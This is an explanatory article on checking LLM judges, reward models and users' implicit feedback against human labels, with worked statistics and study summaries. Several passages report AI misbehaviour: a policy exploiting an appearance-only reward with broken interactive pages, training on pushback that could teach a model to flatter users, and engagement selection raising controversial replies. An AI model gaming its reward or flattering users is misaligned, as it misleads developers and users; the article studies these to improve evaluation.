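An automatic judge or a reward model can label every response a developer has, while assessors can carefully examine a few hundred. The developer can use the assessors' labels to find out how far to trust the automatic ones. To check a judge, assessors label a random sample of its items without seeing its labels, and the developer compares the two sets item by item. To check a reward model, the developer looks at whether it gives a higher score to the response the assessors prefer.

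### Precision, recall and bias

Suppose a judge and a team of assessors both look for factual errors in 400 responses.

| | Judge flags an error | Judge flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors find an error | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Assessors find nothing | 30 | 290 | 320 |
| Total | 90 | 310 | 400 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 60 of 90, or 67%. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flags, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The judge and the assessors agree on 350 of the 400 responses (88%), but a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the assessors on 80% and have a recall of zero.

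A developer who deletes every flagged response from the training data needs high precision, because at 67% a third of the deleted responses would be sound. A developer looking for dangerous answers needs high recall. Assessors who check only the flagged responses can measure precision but not recall, because the errors the judge missed are among the responses it didn't flag.

Systematic bias is the average difference between the judge's labels and the assessors'. This judge reports errors in 22.5% of responses and the assessors in 20%, so its bias is 2.5 percentage points. The bias is small because the false alarms and the missed errors mostly cancel out.

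When a judge compares two models, its errors may mostly favour one of them. Suppose the judge and the assessors disagree on 40 of 400 pairs. If 20 errors favour each model, the judge's win rate is correct. If 36 favour the new model and 4 favour the old one, the new model gets 32 extra wins, and its win rate is 8 percentage points too high. In both cases, agreement is 90% and Cohen's kappa is about 0.80.

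Dividing the pairs by style can show where the bias comes from. Suppose the new model wrote the longer answer in 200 of the pairs, and these include 34 of the 36 errors in its favour and one of the 4 against it. The judge then inflates the new model's win rate by 16.5 points when its answer is longer and hardly at all otherwise. The overall figure of 8 points would be far too low for another model that always wrote the longer answer. A reward model trained on choices by raters who favour long answers can have the same bias.

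Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then calculate statistical significance from the judge's scores alone. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to show that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because random errors widen the margin of error, so a judge with few random errors and a small bias gives a precise but wrong answer. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result, even after precautions such as combining several judges and validating them on held-out data.

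### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the manual labels to estimate a judge's bias and remove it from the average:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (assessor − judge) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new one 62% of the time. Assessors label 400 of these pairs, chosen at random, and give the new model 212 wins. The judge gives it 244 on the same pairs. The average difference is (212 − 244) / 400, or −8 points, so the corrected win rate is 54%. Without the correction, the developer would report 62% with a margin of error of only 1 point.

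The margin of the corrected figure depends on both sets of labels:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of judge's labels / number of all items + variance of (assessor − judge) / number of labelled items)

If the judge and the assessors disagree on 100 of the 400 pairs, the second variance is 100/400 − 0.08², or 0.244, and the margin is about 5 points. The 400 manual labels alone would give 53% with the same margin, so the judge adds no precision. If they disagree on only 40 pairs, the variance falls to 0.094 and the margin to about 3 points. The interval then runs from 51% to 57%, so the developer can conclude that the new model is better. Without the judge, assessors would need to label nearly 1,000 pairs to match that precision.

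*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that every extra item the judge labels makes the estimate more precise without adding bias, but the gains soon become very small. In this example, raising the number of judged pairs from 10,000 to a million would cut the margin only from 3.1 points to 3.0, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 manually labelled pairs.

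A refinement gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

corrected average = assessors' average + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the labelled items)

With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it doesn't use the judge. The best weight is about 0.5 when there are 100 disagreements, which cuts the margin from 4.9 points to 4.3. When there are 40, the best weight is about 0.8. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with people's labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.25 with 100 disagreements and 0.65 with 40.

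The correction is valid only if the labelled items are a random sample. If assessors label mainly the difficult pairs, where the judge makes more mistakes, the correction will usually be too large. It also applies only to the average. The developer still doesn't know which of the other 9,600 comparisons the judge got wrong, so the method can't repair a training set. The method also treats the assessors' labels as correct, so it doesn't correct any mistakes they share with the judge.

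### Whether a judge can replace an assessor

Even an excellent automatic judge can't always match people who disagree with each other, so Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual people. They have at least three people label the items, then leave out one person at a time and check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others.

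Suppose three assessors choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A. With the third assessor left out, the judge matches both of the others and the third assessor matches neither, so the judge does better. With the first left out, the judge and the first assessor each match one of the other two, and the tie counts for both. The judge beats an assessor if, by a statistically significant amount,

share of items on which the judge does at least as well > share on which the assessor does at least as well − ε

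Here ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.2 for experts. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the people. With enough items, a judge can therefore trail an expert by almost 20 points and still pass. Calderon and colleagues also prove that when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority's answer earns a perfect score, so it can pass while ignoring every minority view.

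In the main results, none of six models from 2024 passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time, and the experts matched each other 66% of the time. From those two figures alone, a reader might have concluded that GPT-4o was good enough.

The test needs the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens when a large crowd supplies the labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of its original distance from 1 in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, it can fall to just above 0.56.

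The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. With each model's best prompt, 95 passed, but trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on a set of restaurant reviews and none passing on ratings of persuasiveness. One image dataset has known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test directly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

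The test is unreliable when people barely agree. A judge that answers at random can pass once alpha among people falls below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that threshold, though MultiPref reaches 0.28. A judge can also pass against everyone's labels but fail against those of one group. On a set of safety ratings, four judges passed overall, but three of them failed against the labels of Latinx raters alone.

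### When more than one label is defensible

Both tests use one label from each person, but a person may consider two labels defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how forcing a choice loses this information. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic when they have to answer yes or no. Perhaps 60% accept only "toxic" and 40% accept only "not toxic". Or perhaps 20% accept only "toxic" and 80% accept either label, and half of the second group picks "toxic". For a moderator who wants to remove anything a reader could reasonably call toxic, 60% of raters support removal in the first case and 100% in the second. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, and the paper proves that nobody can tell the cases apart from those answers alone.

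Forcing people and judges to choose one label can also make the wrong judge look best. If people answer "not toxic" whenever they would accept either label, and a judge that would also accept either answers "toxic", the two will seem to disagree. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first of eight judges on forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh, but Mistral Small came first when the comparison included all the labels that people and judges would accept.

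The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, reports that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen by comparing acceptable labels. But the researchers had to infer which labels the human raters would have accepted from their forced choices, under a range of assumptions, so the 31% shows how large the problem could be, not how large it usually is.

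The simplest remedy is to tell assessors what to do when they can't decide, for example by adding an option for "either is acceptable". For pairwise comparisons, this also shows which automatic judges pick a firm winner when people are divided. If the instructions can't settle every case, assessors can mark all the labels they would accept. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can have people label about 100 items both ways, with a forced choice and with all acceptable labels, and use these to estimate how people would have labelled the rest. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having complete information.

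### How many labels to collect

| Purpose | Items to label | People per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a judge's average | At least 15 | 1 or more | Arawjo |
| Testing a judge as a replacement, with the same people throughout | 50–100, or 100–150 when ε is 0.1 | 3 or more | Calderon and colleagues |
| Testing a judge as a replacement, with different people on different items | About 100 | 3 or more | Omar and colleagues |
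| Estimating which labels people would accept | About 100, labelled both ways | 3 or more | Guerdan and colleagues |

Fifteen is the minimum that Arawjo's software accepts. With 15 labelled pairs, even the better judge in the win-rate example would leave a margin of roughly 15 points. The other figures can require many more judgements than items, since 100 items with three labels each make 300 judgements. Omar and colleagues' real-data estimate of about 100 items comes from judges that passed with 300 items, so a borderline judge may need more. In their simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than people. With 200 items, it accepted 98%.

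A small manual check often can't settle the question that prompted it. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a new way of choosing explanations for people's past behaviour helps a model imitate them. A Gemini judge preferred the new method in 54.7% of comparisons, leaving out ties. Two people working blind on 100 pairs preferred it 60.7% of the time, and a judge from another model family preferred it 52.1% of the time. The human result supports the new method, but its margin of error is around 7 to 10 points, too wide to show which judge is more accurate. That matters because the Gemini judge had also selected the explanations, so the new method may have benefited from matching that judge's preferences.

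### Using the same labels to tune and to test

Developers often use manual labels to improve a judge's prompt and then use the same labels to report how well the judge agrees with people. Arawjo notes that systems for building judges rarely keep separate labels for these two purposes. Suppose a judge's labels would match assessors' labels 80% of the time in the long run with any of ten prompts, and a developer tests all ten on the same 100 items. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best prompt will typically show about 86% agreement. Testing that prompt on a second set of labeled items, not used to choose it, would give an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

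Using the same labels to tune a judge and to correct for its bias can also make the correction too small. Tuning may remove more of the judge's errors on the labelled items than on other items, so prediction-powered inference, which estimates bias from the labelled items, would underestimate it.

Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, chose one of three judges by comparing their rankings of data-analysis reports with those of four experts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. On one dataset, the strictest judge had the highest average agreement, at 0.55, compared with 0.45 and 0.40 for the others. But its agreement varied between experts with a standard deviation of 0.30, and each ranking covered only five reports, so a different set of reports could easily have changed which judge scored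 highest. The 0.55 also comes from the same expert rankings used to choose the judge.

### A reward that ranks well but scores too high

*CogEvol* (2026) trains models to write interactive teaching pages. Its reward combines scores from judges that look at screenshots with results from a program that operates the page's controls. To check this reward, the paper compares it with human ratings of 128 pages. The reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25 on a common scale from 0 to 1, but the two put the pages in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.749.

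For training, the order of the scores matters more than their average, because the team's algorithm compares pages written for the same prompt. Adding 0.29 to every score would change nothing. But the gap between the reward and the human rating was not the same for every page. The reward gave zero to 18 pages that failed basic checks, such as having controls that didn't respond, because the team wanted to stop the policy from earning reward with pages that don't work. The human rater gave some credit to 13 of those 18. On the other 110 pages, the reward must therefore have averaged about 0.63 and the human ratings about 0.28.

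The correlation may overstate how well the reward ranks pages in training. The sample includes weak pages from a small model and strong pages from a large one, so the reward could score well largely by distinguishing the two models. In training it has to rank eight pages that one model wrote for one prompt, so the correlation within those groups of eight would be a better test. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose the judges' prompts, which may have inflated the correlation somewhat.

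### When the judge or the policy changes

A measured bias applies only to the version of the judge that produced the labels. When the CogEvol team rewrote its judges' prompts, the average score for scientific correctness on the same 500 pages fell from 4.88 out of 5 to 3.54, and the share with full marks fell from 91% to 3%. A developer who scored last month's model with the old prompt and this month's with the new one would mistake the effect of the new prompt for a sharp drop in quality. The team avoids this by rescoring all its earlier models whenever the reward changes.

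Switching the model behind a judge can have a similar effect, even if the prompt stays the same. Gan and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge when they checked it against experts, then switched to GPT-4.1-nano for their main experiment. The agreement of 0.55 is between the experts and the GPT-4o judge, but the improvement they report, from 61.64 to 65.86 points out of 100, is in scores from the GPT-4.1-nano judge.

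A developer can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of labelled pairs and running the judge on it after every update. Suppose 30 of 400 verdicts change, 24 in favour of the new model and 6 against. The new model's win rate then rises by 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the shift is probably real. The developer can compare the old and new verdicts with the assessors' existing labels to see whether the update made the judge more or less accurate.

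A fixed set of manually labelled responses doesn't protect against a policy that learns to exploit the judge, because the responses that exploit it may not exist yet when assessors label the set. An earlier version of CogEvol's reward scored pages only on their appearance, and for educational games the policy learned to write pages with attractive opening screens and broken controls. Game scores fell by 9.7 points under the old reward during this stage of training. When the team rescored the games with the program that operates the controls, they had fallen by 36 points, to 18.8 out of 100. A model trained with that program in its reward scored 57.6. In manual tests, the share of unusable pages fell from 6 of 24 to 3 of 30, but the prompts differed and a change this small could be due to chance.

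Assessors therefore need to label fresh responses from the current policy as training proceeds. Suppose the judge's estimate of the policy's win rate over an older model rises from 60% to 75% during training, while the judge's bias in the policy's favour grows from 3 percentage points to 12. The corrected win rate has risen only from 57% to 63%, so 9 of the 15 points of apparent progress came from the judge's growing bias. Assessors of the CogEvol games would also have had to play them, because they couldn't have seen the broken controls in screenshots either.

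## Checking users' implicit feedback against manual labels

Assessors can label only a few hundred fresh responses at a time, but users give implicit feedback on the current model every day, at no cost to the developer. To use this feedback, the developer needs to determine for each exchange whether the user expressed feedback, whether the response was faulty, and whether the correction would suit other users who made the same request.

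| What happens | Feedback? | Faulty response? | Would the correction suit others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User points out that the code is missing an import line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan | Yes | No | No |
| User disputes a correct statement | Yes | No | No |
| User thanks the model for a wrong answer | Yes | Yes | No correction given |
| User moves on after a wrong answer | No | Yes | No correction given |

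Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the recipe example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They point out that such a message could help personalise a model but shouldn't change its answer for everyone.

Assessors can keep the questions separate by answering them in order. They first read the conversation only as far as the response and record any faults, so the user's complaint can't influence which faults they find. They then read the user's next message, label any feedback in it and decide whether the correction would suit other people.

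### What complaints catch and what they miss

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 300 of them get negative feedback. Assessors check a random 150 of those 300 and a random 150 of the other 9,700.

| | Responses | Assessed | Found faulty | Estimated total faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | 300 | 150 | 90 (60%) | 180 |
| No negative feedback | 9,700 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 970 |
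| All | 10,000 | 300 | 105 | 1,150 |

Negative feedback detects faulty responses with a precision of 60% and a recall of 16% (180 of 1,150). The recall estimate has to weight the two samples because they came from groups of very different sizes. Without weighting, recall would appear to be 86%, since 90 of the 105 faulty responses in the samples drew a complaint.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group, the responses without a complaint. Its fault rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the true number of faulty responses in this group could be from about 500 to 1,440, and recall could be from 11% to 26%. Assessing 600 of these responses instead of 150 would narrow the range for recall to roughly 13% to 20%, while checking more of the complaints would hardly narrow it.

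Complaints are still a good way to find faults to study. An assessor who reads 150 responses with complaints finds 90 faulty ones, six times as many as in 150 responses without complaints. But a developer who treated the absence of a complaint as approval would put 970 faulty responses into the training data as good examples.

### Why users miss faults and dispute correct answers

Users can't complain about faults they don't notice. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed three AI recommendations for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds. One recommendation was sound, one broke a requirement the person had in front of them, and one made a factual error that contradicted its own source. Six people found the broken requirement, and only one found the factual error.

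The main experiment, with 180 people, used only broken requirements. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied and felt better understood, but spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. A developer who added such questions to a product might see fewer complaints even if the responses had as many faults as before. In the earlier example, a drop in recall from 16% to 12% would remove a quarter of the justified complaints.

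Users also seem to mind some faults more than others. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected satisfaction ratings for 194 conversations, 45 of which contained a failure. The average rating was 4.54 for conversations without a failure, 3.57 for those with factual errors and 2.80 for those in which the model misinterpreted the request. The 3.57 is a rough figure because only seven conversations had known factual errors. Users probably gave these higher ratings than misinterpretations because some only partly noticed the error. Finding a false statement takes knowledge or a search, whereas users can easily tell when a model has answered the wrong question.

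People also object to correct responses. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real conversations in which the model explicitly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A language model judged whether the position taken in the response was correct and whether the user's next message disputed it.

| Model's response | Users who pushed back when the model was right | Users who pushed back when it was wrong |
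|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's view | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users were more likely to push back when a response correctly challenged them than when it mistakenly agreed with them. If a developer counted pushback as a sign of a bad response, training could penalise justified disagreement more often than false agreement and teach the policy to flatter people. The comparison is exploratory, and the conversations weren't randomly assigned to the four groups. Two language models that judged correctness agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), so manual labels could change the exact rates.

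Dissatisfied users may not show it in their replies. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The researchers then tried to identify the 17.8% of later messages that followed such a response. Their best method scored 33.2% on precision averaged over all levels of recall, where random guessing would score 17.8%. The same kind of classifier scored 32.0% when it read only the model's response, so the users' replies added very little. The dataset is small and the results varied between random splits of it, but they give no reason to think that a careful reader could identify most dissatisfaction from what users write next.

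### Finding the feedback that users do give

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) hand-labelled 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with language models, before trying to extract feedback automatically. After they removed conversations that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

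| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Only 18 of the 101 cases were explicit corrections. A second person relabelled some of the conversations. The two labellers agreed on what counted as feedback with a kappa of 0.65, so even people find some messages hard to classify.

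The researchers then used Mixtral, an open language model, to find the feedback. It returned 134 cases, 58 of them correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Many of the mistakes were debatable. In one conversation, a user asked how the model worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the human labeller considered it a new question.

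These figures measure how accurately a detector identifies feedback, not how accurately that feedback identifies faulty responses, and the errors from both steps add up. Suppose a developer collects complaints using a detector with 43% precision, and 60% of real complaints follow a faulty response, as in the earlier example. Of every 100 messages the detector flags, 43 are real complaints, and about 26 of those follow a faulty response. If the other 57 messages follow faulty responses at the background rate of 10%, they add about 6 more. In total, only about 32% of the flagged responses would be faulty, rather than the 60% the developer might have expected.

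Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, pointed out that the earlier hand labels were sparse. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, some from the same collection and some from WildChat, a set of chats closer to everyday use. Two of them labelled about half the conversations independently and reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback. In long conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback.

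GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 69% on conversations cut off at a message known to contain feedback. When it had to label every message in a whole conversation, its recall fell to 36% and its precision to 61%. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones are more precise. In Huang's study, 88% of the messages that GPT-6.1 Sol classified as pushback also had a human label for negative feedback, but the model's recall on a separate public set of disagreements was only about 45%. Pushback is a narrower category than negative feedback, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

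Praise needs checking too, because a developer who trained on all praised responses would reward some that complied with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average in both the LMSYS and WildChat data. In some of the conversations they read, users praised the model for answering an improper request, and in some cases encouraged it to continue with a harmful task. Requests that led to praise were also less well written than average in LMSYS, though they were better written in WildChat.

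One way to handle such cases is to label the user's verdict and its fairness separately. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the team behind the Qwen models did this with records of senior software engineers using a coding assistant. For each message, an automatic judge labelled the user's verdict on the previous response as positive, negative or neutral, quoted the words that showed it, and recorded whether the verdict was fair. If the assistant had followed its instructions correctly and the user still rejected the result, the judge could mark the feedback as negative but unreasonable. Across 535,737 rounds of conversation, excluding the opening requests, it labelled 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

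The judge model was instructed to choose "neutral" whenever the evidence was ambiguous, which should raise precision but lower recall. A neutral label therefore doesn't show that the user was satisfied. The same model made both judgements from the same text, so a single misreading of the task could make both wrong. Assessors who ran the code could check the fairness labels independently.

### Whether corrections lead to better responses

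In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on responses that users had praised, and a human rater preferred the new versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. This doesn't show how much the users' praise contributed, because the originals had been trained only to continue text, and training on almost any reasonable set of chat responses might have improved them.

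Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test with negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. One version of the prompt contained only the request, while the other also included the original answer and the complaint. They trained two small models on each set of new answers. An automatic judge scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, and on WildBench, a set of longer and more complex requests from real users.

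| Trained model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already contain clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess users' unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

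Errors in the data could also have contributed. The researchers selected the complaints automatically, and at the 61% precision they measured, about four in ten of the selected messages would have contained no feedback. They also selected conversations only by whether the user seemed dissatisfied, without checking whether the correction would suit other users. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model in 2026 to filter out corrections that wouldn't suit other users, it kept only 47.9% of the feedback. A human annotator checked 165 of the filter's decisions and marked 86.1% correct, but the annotator could see the model's verdict and reasoning, which makes agreement more likely.

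Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that the feedback was useful and that automatic judges missed the improvement. They had models revise 1,000 real responses that users had criticised, once with the user's feedback and once without. Another model checked whether each revision addressed the feedback. Revisions by the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 53% and 26%.

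A judge that compared the two revisions reached the opposite verdict. It saw the conversation up to the original request but not the user's complaint, and it preferred Gemini's revision made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback in 32.5%. When only the revision made with feedback had passed the check, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

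Liu and colleagues had found signs of the same problem. In their LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the answer written with access to the user's complaint only 19% of the time when given the original request alone, but 48% when also given the complaint. An evaluator that doesn't know what the user wanted will often prefer an answer that ignores it.

### Testing the reply

The argument depends on the check of whether a revision addressed the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared this check with manual labels on synthetic and real responses. To make the synthetic ones, they planted errors in responses to difficult questions, for instance by reversing a cause and its effect or deleting an essential step, so they knew exactly what a revision had to fix. The check agreed with manual labels with a kappa of 0.81 on 94 revisions of these synthetic responses, but only 0.24 on 63 revisions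 of real ones.

Raw agreement may have been fairly high despite the low kappa. If the check and the annotators each passed 80% of the revisions, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76%. The sample is also small, so the margin of error is at least 0.2. Even so, the check is much less trustworthy on real conversations, which are the ones a developer cares about.

Random errors in the check probably don't explain the result. In 215 of the 1,000 real cases for the larger model, the revision with feedback passed and the one without it failed. The overall pass rates imply that the reverse happened in about 25 cases. Random errors would produce false cases of both kinds about equally often, so they could account for only about 25 of the 215. If the check made random errors equally often on both sets of revisions, the measured gap of 19 points would understate the true gap.

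Errors that favour one set of revisions are a bigger concern. The check tests whether a revision addressed the user's feedback. A model that has seen the feedback can make the requested change even if the user is mistaken, and the check may then record a fault as fixed when the original response was right. Part of the gap between 89% and 70% may therefore come from following mistaken feedback rather than from better answers. The researchers accept that the check is only an approximation on real data.

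The synthetic results are stronger. Gemini removed the planted error 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without it. In 205 cases, only the revision made with feedback removed the error. The judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of these cases, preferred the one that was still wrong in 39.0%, and declared a tie in the rest, so it can miss real corrections. It also made more mistakes on errors that Gemini couldn't fix by itself, which suggests that models struggle to recognise the faults they struggle to fix.

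However, the feedback in this test was better than most users provide. The model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, which explained how to fix the error. When the feedback was only that the answer was wrong, Gemini's success rate rose by only about 3 points. The researchers also didn't train any models, so they can't show that judge bias caused Liu and colleagues' mixed training results. The automatic judge in that earlier study did record improvements on MT-Bench, so a general bias against feedback can't be the whole explanation.

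Manual assessment could settle more of the dispute if people answered narrow questions about the responses, which is more practical than choosing the better revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotators try to choose on a small scale and found it too difficult, because the responses were long and covered subjects the annotators didn't know. Without knowing which revision used the feedback, an assessor with the right expertise can record whether the original response had the alleged fault, whether each revision still has it, and whether either revision introduced a new one. The first answer would let researchers exclude cases in which the user was wrong, and the last would identify revisions that satisfy the complaint but damage something else. The annotators in the small-scale test said they couldn't rule out such damage.

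### Judging satisfaction in developers' prompts

A developer may also want to know whether users were satisfied, regardless of whether the response was correct. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied this in *Reading Between the Lines* with 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. They used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed a response. The model classified about 8% of all messages as positive or negative, while users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6%.

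The first version often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate the developer's own words from computer-generated text. They then repeated the analysis on the developer's words alone.

To check the labels, two of the researchers independently read 50 messages from each sentiment category. Their protocol tells people to judge the user's perceived satisfaction and not the correctness of the response, which they often couldn't establish without knowing the whole task. The annotator reads the user's message first. If its meaning is unclear, the annotator looks at the user's previous prompt, the response in between and the assistant's next reply. The labels are:

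- **Satisfied**, if the user expresses thanks or moves smoothly to the next step.
- **Unsatisfied**, if the user complains, corrects the assistant or reports a new error that its suggestion caused.
- **Cannot judge**, if the user changes the subject or pastes an error without comment, or if the annotator can't decide within about three minutes.

The two researchers' agreement had a kappa of 0.72 before they discussed their differences. The automatic labels matched the final manual labels 75% of the time overall (85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive).

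The 75% figure for neutral messages is important because about 75% of all messages were in that category. If the percentages apply to messages grouped by their automatic label, as the sampling suggests, then a quarter of the neutral messages, or about 19% of all messages, expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. That is more than twice the 8% in which the sentiment analysis detected either. As in the example of 10,000 responses, a modest error rate in the largest group can produce more errors than the total number of cases the method detects.

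The protocol's one weak rule allows annotators to treat an apology in the assistant's next reply as a sign that the user was dissatisfied. But an apology only shows how the assistant interpreted the user's message, and an assistant that apologises too readily would make its users look unhappier than they were. Annotators could avoid this by recording their verdict before they read that reply.

We also can't tell from these labels whether dissatisfied developers were right. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that someone may be frustrated by a correct response they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Developers who returned to the assistant in later weeks had earlier expressed slightly more positive sentiment (a correlation of 0.15). Satisfaction labels are therefore most useful for choosing which conversations an assessor should check for correctness.

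### Replies, reading time and mouse movements

Users' behaviour can serve as feedback even when they write nothing about the response. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), an early study of such feedback, used millions of messages from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot. The researchers trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a response, had the chatbot generate 20 candidates, and selected the one with the best predicted reaction.

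The chatbot's behaviour depended on which signal the researchers used to select responses. When they selected responses that were likely to get any reply, 24.5% were controversial, compared with 17.0% for the original chatbot, and people liked them no better overall. When they selected for a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% were controversial, and people preferred these responses to the original ones. A user may keep talking because a response was helpful or because it was provocative, so counting replies rewards both. Labelling a sample of the selected responses for specific faults revealed the increase in controversial responses, which engagement figures would not have shown.

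*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that recorded how people read. Its 59 paid workers asked language models about topics they had chosen, while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 comparisons, workers also said which of two responses they preferred. Reward models given only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, compared with 64% for a model that also used reading behaviour.

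People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse movements were more useful than eye movements, especially for long responses, which people had to scroll through. Accuracy was 62.7% without eye data and 60.9% without mouse data. This is convenient for developers because websites can record mouse movements without a camera, although doing so still raises privacy concerns.

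The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the comparisons, including those they later tested the model on. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%, which is still better than the text-only models, but by 5 or 6 points instead of about 9. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew that the website was tracking them, so ordinary users may behave differently.

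Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. Training on predictions from text and mouse movements raised an automatic judge's scores by 0.35 points out of 10, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. Their human check was much smaller, with 30 prompts answered by one model, and it tested the version that also used eye movements. People rated those responses significantly higher overall, but not for factual accuracy.

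The study was designed to predict preferences, and the website offered topics that people had probably heard of but didn't know well. A confident false statement might hold these readers' attention as long as a true one. Assessors could test this by checking the facts in both responses of each pair and seeing whether readers spent more time on the accurate response, or only on the one they preferred.

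## Training on user reactions and deciding whether to release the model

Developers can't reliably tell from replies, reading time or mouse movements whether a user was pleased. A heart or a thumbs-up is a clearer sign, which makes it an attractive training reward. Meta and OpenAI have both tried this on chatbots with very large numbers of users. In both cases, users reacted well, but the responses got worse in ways that the reactions didn't show.

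### Meta's heart reactions

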